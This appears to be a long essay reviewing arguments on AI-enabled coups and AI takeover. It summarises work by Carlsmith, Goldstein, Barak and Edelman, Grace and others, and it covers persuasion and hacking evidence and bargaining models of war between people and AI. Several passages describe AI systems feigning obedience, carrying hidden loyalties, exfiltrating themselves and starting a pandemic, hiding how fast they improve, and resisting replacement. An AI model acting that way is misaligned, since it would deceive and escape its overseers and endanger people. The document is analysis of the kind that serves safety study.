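The risk of an AI-enabled coup may be highest in countries that don't build frontier AI. A commenter on *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* suggested that the most exposed states would have weak institutions, rely on a few critical computer systems and have little civilian control over the military. Rules that American AI companies and the US government agree on may do little to protect such states.

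### Human takeover or AI takeover?

Bales excludes coups from AI takeover because people hold the power afterwards. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, Davidson treats the two as closely related. He argues that they could happen in similar ways, and that audits, monitoring and better security would help prevent both. He adds that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

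A human takeover can also turn into an AI takeover. A coup leader might rely on AI systems that only pretend to obey him, and rule only until they no longer need him. In the discussion of Davidson's post, one participant asked how to classify a leader who thinks he is in charge when the AI systems keep him only because a human leader is convenient in international politics. A sensible test is whether the systems would obey an order that went against their aims. If they would refuse, AI has taken over, even if the leader thinks he is in charge.

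Hidden loyalties are harder to classify. Suppose a chief executive secretly makes her company's AI systems loyal to her, then dies without having told anyone. Two years later, autonomous weapons that inherited the loyalty decide to act and capture the capital on her behalf. AI systems have seized power and no living person holds it, so this looks like an AI takeover. But the systems are doing what she wanted. Greenblatt's definition requires misaligned AI that no human group controls, and whether these systems are misaligned depends on whether we judge them by her intentions or by those of the company and its customers.

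Now suppose she lives to stage the coup herself, rules for ten years and dies, and the systems go on enforcing her last instructions. This began as a human coup and nobody has seized power since, but no living person governs. If she were in prison rather than dead, the systems might still accept her orders once she got out, and she would keep some power in the meantime.

The most useful test is whether any living person can still change what the systems do. By this test, the 2034 seizure is an AI takeover, and in the other version AI rule begins on the day she dies. The distinction matters less to an auditor who finds a planted loyalty, because removing it is urgent whoever or whatever planted it. That could be an employee, a foreign power or, as Forethought points out, a misaligned AI system, and the auditor may not know which.

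### Which would be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than one by a person using AI, though he presents this as a rough note and is not confident in it. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and harmless and can monitor them far more closely. He also considers current models kinder than people generally are.

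But the comparison has to be between the people and AI systems that would seize the world, because average ones would not. This can reverse the result of comparing averages. Suppose, with invented numbers and with higher scores being better, that people's values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems' values average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3 because nobody knows much about what future systems will want. If both follow a bell curve and only those below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

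Davidson raises this problem himself, then argues that a single cut-off is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect the law and cooperate with others, and only partly on their long-term goals. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. People who seize the world, though, are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and may be sadistic or vengeful. His main doubt is that future training may mostly reward systems for completing tasks, and a system with the resulting drives might fill the future with things worthless to people.

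Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One thought the argument holds only if alignment is easy, because if alignment is hard, AI systems are both more likely to take over and more likely to have bad values when they do. Another wrote that reinforcement learning often produces goals that trainers never intended, and that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants it.

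A third commenter replied that every ruler so far has needed other people, and that Hitler might have killed nearly everybody if he could have replaced anyone with machines. The critic answered that people mostly want things from other people, such as love or fear, and that humanity could recover from a terrible dictatorship but not from extinction. The chance of recovery is a good reason to prefer the human ruler, but a weaker one if his AI systems could keep his regime in power forever. If an AI takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, most AI takeovers would leave survivors too.

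How bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI takeover affects how hard people should work to prevent coups. Davidson argued in *AI-enabled coups* that this work would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad, because so few people do it. A commenter objected that, on this assumption, a coup could be beneficial. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it but prevent an AI takeover, then a coup reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10%.

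The doubtful step is that a coup would prevent an AI takeover. Another participant replied that a coup leader has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use people to control them, since most people oppose him. This gives misaligned systems an excellent opportunity. If p is the chance of an AI takeover without a coup and q the chance after one, the coup reduces the expected loss only if

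0.1 × (1 − q) + q < p

If p is 20%, q has to be below about 11%, so the coup would have to nearly halve the risk. If the AI systems seized a country and then gave it to the person who ordered the coup, that would suggest that they were fairly well aligned and that an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup.

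## Could AI systems take over by out-thinking people?

A coup leader gives his AI systems resources such as offices, money and people who already obey him. An AI system acting for itself would have to get these through its own abilities. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six that it could use: strategy (planning for distant goals), social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity, and "intelligence amplification", which means improving AI systems, including itself.

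A system that has one of these abilities can use it to get others. A system that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else could steal computing time to run more copies of itself, or steal money and pay people to do what it does badly. One that is good at research could sell inventions and hire lobbyists with the proceeds. Intelligence amplification is the most versatile of the six because a system that becomes more capable in general also gets better at the other five.

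Each of these exchanges can fail. Owners can disconnect stolen computers, and governments can confiscate a fortune. In Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. Another participant countered that the Italian mafia runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and stops the rest from working together. An AI system might similarly protect its gains by keeping its opponents divided.

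### Winning by unforeseeable means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are confident that a superintelligence would find a way to take over. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry about future systems that would be better than every person at almost every mental task and smarter than humanity collectively. The switches in computer chips flip far faster than neurons fire, so such a system could in principle think thousands of times faster than people. It could also remember more and copy itself within minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, and they expect the system to use strategies that nobody can anticipate today.

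*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the book's online supplement, uses chess to explain how you can predict who will win without predicting how. If you played the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, you couldn't tell which moves he would make, but you could tell that he would beat you. Unless you were a chess master, you would probably lose even if he started without one of his rooks. Being smarter at chess partly means being able to win with fewer resources.

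The chess example is a good answer to people who feel safe because they can't think of a way for AI to win. But Carlsen would lose to most club players if he had only a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces. An AI system would start with a much bigger handicap than a missing rook, because people own the factories, command the armies and control the electricity supply. So the argument works only if the AI's advantage in intelligence outweighs people's advantage in resources, and the chess example doesn't show how large either advantage would be.

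How much extra intelligence helps also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Grace (2022) uses this game in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to explain what she calls headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. She guesses that most important tasks have a lot of it, but considers the question open. Headroom seems most likely in contests, where a small improvement can be enough to beat an opponent, and least likely in tasks that people already do almost perfectly or where chance limits everyone.

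Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story about a system called Sable. It steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then makes itself superintelligent and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Sable relies on its intellect throughout, but if the pandemic is what breaks human resistance, the takeover is by force.

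Kraus objects that in the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and investigators blame its cyberattacks on human hackers and never suspect AI of causing the plague. He adds that people could stop a real system at every obstacle in the story, for example with better security at AI companies and laboratories, or with cheap AI models that monitor the more capable ones. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead.

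### Planning in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt that it will be much better at strategy. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is long-term if people can't judge the plan with any confidence until someone has carried it out, as with a company's ten-year strategy.

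Barak and Edelman's main argument is that extra intelligence helps little with long-range prediction. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones for several days, but their advantage shrinks with time, and eventually no model does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similar, because many people interact and are hard to predict. Beyond some horizon, a brilliant planner and a sensible one would both rely on rules of thumb. Extra intelligence would then help an engineer a great deal but a chief executive much less.

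Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. The company heads nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

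They also expect long-term planning to be hard to learn by reinforcement learning. If a system gets its reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − p)^H

If a system had a 1% chance of failing at each step, it would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system learning to run a country also can't go back to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can.

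Barak and Edelman argue that an AI system with long-term goals would have to defeat people who have AI tools of their own. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The human firm would have nearly the same engineering ability and would lack only the AI's long-term strategy, which Barak and Edelman don't expect to help much. They also expect AI tools with short-term goals to help people protect important computers from hackers.

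A reader of their essay replied that an AI system needs only one elaborate plan that gives it a large advantage, so it isn't enough to show that most such plans fail. This is fair, but the system would also have to recognise the good plan before trying it, and chaos makes that difficult. A more serious objection is that people can control things they can't predict. A trader who can't predict next year's prices can still get rich by reacting faster than everyone else every day. An AI system could pursue power this way, taking each opportunity as it came and correcting its mistakes. Each step could be a short-term task of the kind Barak and Edelman expect AI to do better than people.

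The Swedish figures are also weak evidence about machines. Boards and voters choose leaders partly for their connections, ambition and trustworthiness, and every man in the data was within the normal human range of intelligence. In a discussion of *Against intelligence*, a commenter argued that even if intelligence counts for little among people, a superintelligence would be too far outside that range for the same to be true of it. For example, it might need only an internet connection to find many security flaws that nobody else knew about.

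AI systems have become much better at long tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote. In March 2025 METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported that the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and that the length of task models could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents could keep up their attack on Hugging Face for several days. This progress weakens the argument that systems can't learn to carry out many steps in a row. It affects the argument from chaos less, because a program that takes a month to write is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense if people can test it when it is finished. A better test of that argument would be whether an AI system could run a business for several years, against competitors with equally good AI tools, and do much better than a human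 manager.

### From intelligence to power

Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains why humans rule the earth. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that millions of people have built up and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. On this view, a machine slightly smarter than a person is unlikely to invent better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

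Grace also finds little sign that clever people gain control over others. By one estimate, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is useful but far from enough to take over the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and AI systems might have none of these. They usually can't own property or vote. If customers pay for an AI system's work, the money goes to its owner. An employer who doesn't understand a system's aims also has a reason to prefer a person.

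Grace's argument from society works best against a single machine. Many copies of an AI system could form a society, and a reader commenting on *The mistake of conflating intelligence* points out that they could share memories and skills much more easily than people. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. She also accepts that systems with as much combined ability as a million present-day civilisations could probably take over. Her objection then depends on how much of this work AI systems can do before people notice a problem, and how much of it they would devote to gaining power for themselves.

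The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people should worry about power rather than intelligence. People have always used tools to gain more power than their bodies and brains allow. A very capable AI system gains power only with access to money, machines or other people's decisions, so companies and governments can improve its abilities while limiting what it may do. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

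Their distinction is sound, but it may give less protection than it seems to. Competing companies have a reason to give AI more access, because a system that must wait for permission is slower. Some abilities also let a system take access that nobody gave it. For example, a system that is good at hacking can get into a bank account without the owner's permission, and one that is good at lying may persuade the owner to give permission.

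Part of the dispute comes from the definition of intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks these men are competent but not what people imagine when they think of superintelligence. If intelligence means the ability to get what you want, a superintelligence would defeat humanity by definition, and the argument has the same fault as Warwick's.

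A reader answered Patel by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be a large part of what makes people powerful even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Patel doesn't conclude that people are safe. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI system to out-think the world. Whether that counts as a takeover by intellect depends on whether the firms' AI systems gain power for themselves or for shareholders who can still replace them.

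### Evidence on persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that AI could take over through social manipulation. They pointed out that being much more intelligent than a dog doesn't help you much when you want its bone. Later experiments show that AI is better than people at one kind of persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them. The researchers assigned participants at random and didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. Participants rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.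 A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Some of the humans had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and the debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
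|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI was held to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it provides rather than from subtle insight into human psychology.

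The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes didn't last. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect reliably. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

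*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive, using 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Later training mattered more, with a difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The researchers also trained another model to pick the most persuasive of several replies. With its help, a small, openly available model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so developers of the largest models can't keep this ability to themselves.

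Making AI systems more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

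These results fall far short of control over a population. Talking to 40 million voters for 14 minutes each would take about 9.3 million hours of conversation. A company that can run millions of copies of a model could supply this in an afternoon, but it would have trouble getting 40 million people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important practical limit, since their participants were paid and many voters don't want to discuss politics. Opposing parties could also use AI. Even a shift of 1.9 points might decide a close election, but the winner would be a human candidate, and an AI system would still need a way to make that candidate obey.

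An AI system might instead concentrate on a few people, such as an official with the right password or the head of an AI company. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because they measured average effects on strangers who had nothing to lose by changing their minds, while the official could go to prison. They also don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus goes only slightly against a person's own interests. But an AI system could talk to the official every day for years, and nobody has measured what effect that would have.

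### Evidence on hacking, research and forecasting

Hacking is the most direct way for an AI system to get something its owners didn't intend it to have. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had AI models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks takes 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete it, though only in a minority of its attempts. The simulated network had no defenders to notice the intruder and respond, so the result doesn't show that the model could do the same to a well-protected company. But the attack on Hugging Face did show that AI agents can break into a real company.

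Controlling a network is different from controlling the people who use it. An AI system with access to a ministry's computers could read its letters, move its money and learn which officials had something to hide, which would help it manipulate people. It could not make the staff carry out orders they thought were fake, and once they discovered it, they could disconnect the machines or work on paper. Hacking would contribute most to a takeover if it stayed secret for a long time, or if the ministry could no longer work without its computers. AI can also help owners find and repair security flaws, so an attacker's chances of success depend on whether owners do this before the attack.

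Google DeepMind had already reported useful research results in May 2025 from AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also improved some of the code used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by about 1%. This is a modest form of intelligence amplification. If every round of improvement saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and Grace is right that a feedback loop can be real without being fast. The speed would depend on how much each round saved and how quickly the next one followed.

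AlphaEvolve could test its ideas on a computer, whereas new drugs and weapons need slower physical experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn much more from existing data, run better simulations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts it would make something like microscopic factories easy, especially for a system only moderately smarter than people. Even a useful discovery gives an AI system no power if the company that owns the system also owns the discovery. The system would have to keep some of its inventions secret, or control the money they earned, to rule a country through them.

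Forecasting is the closest we have to a direct test of strategic foresight. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, were still more accurate than the best language model on its test. It expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they continued to improve at the same rate. That would be consistent with the view of Barak and Edelman, who think that the limits of predictability constrain both people and machines. It would be evidence against their view if AI became far more accurate than superforecasters about events several years away. Even then, an AI that could predict the fall of a government might not be able to choose its successor.

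### Persuading people to give up power, and changing what they want

An AI system that was good at persuasion could ask for power openly, and might not need to deceive or corrupt anyone in secret. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing and can't vote but argue movingly that they are an oppressed minority, so there is a constant risk that people will choose to give them power. Suppose they succeed, and a parliament votes to let an AI system appoint every minister and judge. The date, the law and what the system had said would all be on record. If the system had lied about its aims to get the law passed, and had used the law to prevent its repeal, most people would call this a takeover. It would be a takeover by intellect, because persuasion had overcome the opposition.

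The case would be less clear if the system had told the truth. Voters regularly hand power to governments and central banks, and democracies are supposed to make such decisions through honest persuasion. Much would depend on whether voters could take the power back. If a parliament passes a law giving an AI system power and can't repeal it the next year, it has lost that power rather than delegated it, even if every member voted for the law.

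AI systems might instead shape what people want. Imagine that for 30 years most children grow up talking to AI companions. The companions never mention politics, but they gradually encourage people to value comfort and agreement and to find public debate tiresome. By 2060 hardly anyone wants to vote, and people are content to let AI systems make the decisions. Nobody has lied about a law or overcome any opposition, and if people were asked whether they had lost anything, they would sincerely say no.

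This is harder to call a takeover because most definitions compare what happens with what people want or would agree to. If an AI system has changed what people want, their agreement no longer shows that its power is legitimate. But changing what people want can't be enough to make that power illegitimate, because parents, schools, churches and advertisers shape what everyone wants. The AI companions might also have changed people by accident, because their makers trained them to be pleasant. People would then have lost power without any AI system seizing it in Bales's sense. People might also come to follow AI advice just because it was usually good, without anyone trying to change them.

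If the companions had encouraged passivity in order to gain power, this would be an active takeover, though a very slow one. An investigator could look for evidence that the systems had planned it, hidden it, and behaved differently towards people who resisted. It would also help to know whether people in 2030 would have objected if they had seen the result, and whether those who changed their minds in 2060 could still do anything about it. The persuasion experiments covered only one conversation or a few, and most of the effect faded within months, so we can't tell from them how likely such a change is. Daily conversations over decades might have a much larger effect, or people might get used to them and stop listening. Kokotajlo's example, in which persuasive AI makes public debate too tribal to deal with AI risk, would take much less time and would not require anyone to want AI rule.

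## Would an AI that could take over choose to fight?

An AI that could win a war against people, or talk its way into power, might still not try. It would have a reason to try only if it expected to get more of what it wanted that way than by carrying on with its work. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what must be true for trying to take over to make sense from the AI's point of view.

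Some of Carlsmith's conditions concern the kind of system the AI is. It has to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and a takeover has to be among the plans it considers. It also has to care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to seize power and then use it, which rules out a system like Bales's adviser on a single trade. Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because running a business or designing an experiment requires much the same abilities. He is less sure that these systems will care about outcomes over such a long period.

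The remaining conditions concern incentives, which Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have neglected. In a 2025 follow-up, he compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she would enjoy the money while on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

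Carlsmith assumes that the AI decides roughly by expected value, so his framework can be written as a formula. Let P be the chance that a takeover succeeds and T the value to the AI of the world it would then control. I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (its "inhibition"), F is the value of a failed attempt, and S is the value of its best option that doesn't involve a takeover. Trying is rational if

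P × (T − I) + (1 − P) × F > S

which means that P has to be greater than (S − F) / (T − I − F). The scores in this table are invented.

| The AI's situation | S | T | I | F | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It values its ordinary work | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| The same, but the plan requires killing, which it dislikes | 60 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 86% |
| The same as the first, but failure would be terrible for it | 60 | 100 | 0 | −100 | 80% |
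| The same as the first, but victory would wreck the world | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| It already has nearly everything it wants | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| It expects its owner to replace it soon | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

### Why the usual argument assumes an easy victory

Bostrom and Yudkowsky usually imagine an AI that could take over very easily, in many different ways and with almost no risk of failure. Carlsmith argues that their case depends heavily on this assumption. If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore F. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes. For example, a system trained never to lie might find a plan that contains nothing it would count as a lie. The choice then depends only on whether T is greater than S, so the slightest preference for being in charge is enough. Bostrom gives the example of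 a system that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has.

The paperclip plan stops looking sensible if it carries even a 1% risk that somebody will shut the system down and destroy the paperclip. The number of routes to takeover also matters. If an AI could win only by breaking into data centres or deceiving people, even imprecise training against hacking and deception might be enough to stop it.

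An AI that could take over only by violence would face several of the table's obstacles at once. It might dislike killing, people would fight back, and the fighting would damage what it wanted to rule. Carlsmith compares this to a kingdom that someone would happily accept as a gift but could get only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The comparison works best for an AI that wants working factories and willing people. An AI that only wanted nobody to interfere with its computers would lose much less if the fighting destroyed everything else.

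A reader of Carlsmith's post thought that a misaligned AI's values would hardly overlap with ours, so S would be close to zero whatever people offered it, and even a slim chance of success would justify an attempt. But a strange goal can be cheap to satisfy. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them, without the damage and risk of a war. He added that as conquest gets easier, the AI may also get more from a compromise, so it might still gain nothing by fighting. This is a good reason to doubt that different values lead directly to violence, though it assumes that the law would let an AI keep its earnings.

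### War as a failed bargain

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from a similar observation about people, who have conflicts all the time but seldom go to war over them. He considers AI systems with roughly human abilities, goals that conflict with ours and enough collective power to rival a state. He applies a theory of war that the political scientist James Fearon developed for countries. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have shared.

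Suppose AI and humanity are dividing a prize worth 1, which stands for all the land, energy and computing power in dispute. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p. War costs the AI c and people h. The AI can therefore expect p − c from fighting, and people can expect 1 − p − h. Both sides do better with a peaceful division if the AI's share is between

p − c and p + h

Suppose p is 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI then expects 0.6 from a war and people expect 0.2, so any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting. If the AI gets 0.7, people get 0.3, and each side is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

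Fearon's argument that such deals always exist rests on a few assumptions, including that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Either assumption could fail with AI. Bostrom thought that a machine might be more willing than people to risk everything on a single gamble. An off-switch is also hard to divide, because an AI either can disable it or can't. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since the parties can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on something else, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

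### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose both sides expect p to rise to 0.95 next year. The AI would then expect 0.85 from a war and accept no less in a bargain, leaving people with at most 0.15. People expect 0.2 from fighting now, so unless something changes, they do better to attack this year, even though the AI would much rather wait.

The AI could promise people a share of 0.3 next year, and it would benefit if they believed it. But next year it would gain by breaking the promise, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. It could instead give them something now that is worth more than 0.05 and that it couldn't take back later. A cure for a common disease might work, because the people it saved would already have had some of the benefit. Land would be a poor choice, since the AI could conquer it once it was stronger. Peace therefore fails in this example only if the AI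 can neither commit itself to keeping its promise nor compensate people in advance.

In this model, waiting becomes worse for people than fighting when p is about to rise by more than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2. If p rose only to 0.88, people could still get 0.22 by waiting. Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of several kinds of war, including preventive wars like this one. But the result depends on how the damage is counted. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, whoever wins. If that fraction is 20%, the same rise from 0.7 to 0.95 leaves people with 0.24 whether they fight or wait.

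Goldstein expects shifts in power to be unusually large with AI because systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI could speed up its own development. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Gradual shifts are safer because the two sides may be able to keep adjusting the bargain. He therefore suggests limiting how fast AI abilities grow and how far AI systems may improve other AI systems.

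Some concessions would change the balance of power. If an AI agreed to let people switch it off, it would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people if they agreed to let it improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromise would be especially difficult on these questions, and they are probably the ones the two sides would most need to agree on.

In the example, people start the war. An AI that did not want to fight could still be attacked, and if it expected an attack, it might strike first or hide how fast it was improving. But the analogy with rival states leaves out an important difference, because people make AI systems more powerful on purpose, while Israel was not building Iraq's reactor. People can also still switch off weak AI systems without losing much. They would face the choice in the example only if they had let a system become 70% likely to beat them, through carelessness,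 competition or failure to notice.

### Misjudging the other side

War can also break out because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.7, people put theirs at 0.6, and each side expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. The AI then demands at least 0.6 of the prize and people demand at least 0.5. The demands add up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. If people put their chance at 0.45 instead, they would demand only 0.35 and a deal would be possible.

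Goldstein gives many reasons to expect this kind of disagreement. Test scores are a poor measure of fighting ability, and nobody can yet read a model's plans from its inner workings. There has never been a war between people and AI to learn from, and the weapons might be new. The two sides might also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people may refuse to believe that software could be an opponent, in which case they would put their chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

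Fearon argues that countries may not be able to avoid war by simply telling each other how strong they are, because each side gains by exaggerating. An AI would have a further problem, because proving that it could shut down a power grid might require revealing the security flaw it planned to use, which engineers would then fix. If it kept the flaw secret, people might reasonably think it was bluffing. Goldstein recommends better tests and methods for understanding models, which would help people judge the threat without relying on the AI's word.

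### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third main cause concerns how a war would escalate. He imagines each side choosing between limited war, fought to get better terms, and total war, fought to destroy the other side's ability to resist. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

Holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If q is the chance that it will, holding back is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1 × (1 − q). The two are equal when q is 0.5. Human enemies have often become this confident by relying on limits that both recognise, such as a river, a coastline, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when each side can answer a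 violation in kind, and an AI might have no cities or civilians that people could threaten in return. Its data centres might be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill the people the limits were meant to protect.

This argument is stronger on how bad a war would be than on why one would start. Expecting a total war should make both sides more eager to avoid it, since the more each would lose by fighting, the more possible deals both would prefer to war. The argument matters most if a small clash happens by accident. Goldstein adds that AI may force people to decide faster than they can think carefully, and that politicians might attack AI systems to distract voters from unemployment.

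One of Goldstein's remedies is a physical territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, with a border that both sides could recognise. But this territory would also give AI systems the safe headquarters that Karnofsky thinks they would need to fight a war. Some of Goldstein's other proposals would instead make it harder for AI systems to act together, by building them to think in very different ways or giving each one a strong loyalty to a human state.

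### Legal rights as a route to peace

The last row of the table is close to current law, under which an AI system belongs to its developer and has no rights or duties of its own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could make war the default once AI is capable enough. For example, a company whose system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company, and eventually the government, more reason to shut it down. Each side then does best by trying to defeat the other, whatever its opponent does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the system with punishment changes little because it already expects to be switched off.

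Salib and Goldstein don't think a right not to be shut down would solve this, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. People and AI still couldn't rely on a single contract not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it there would be nobody left to sue. But they could make billions of small contracts to trade. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use for its own purposes, and both would gain. The prospect of many more such exchanges would give each side a reason to keep the peace. Property would also give an AI something to lose, so fines could deter it.

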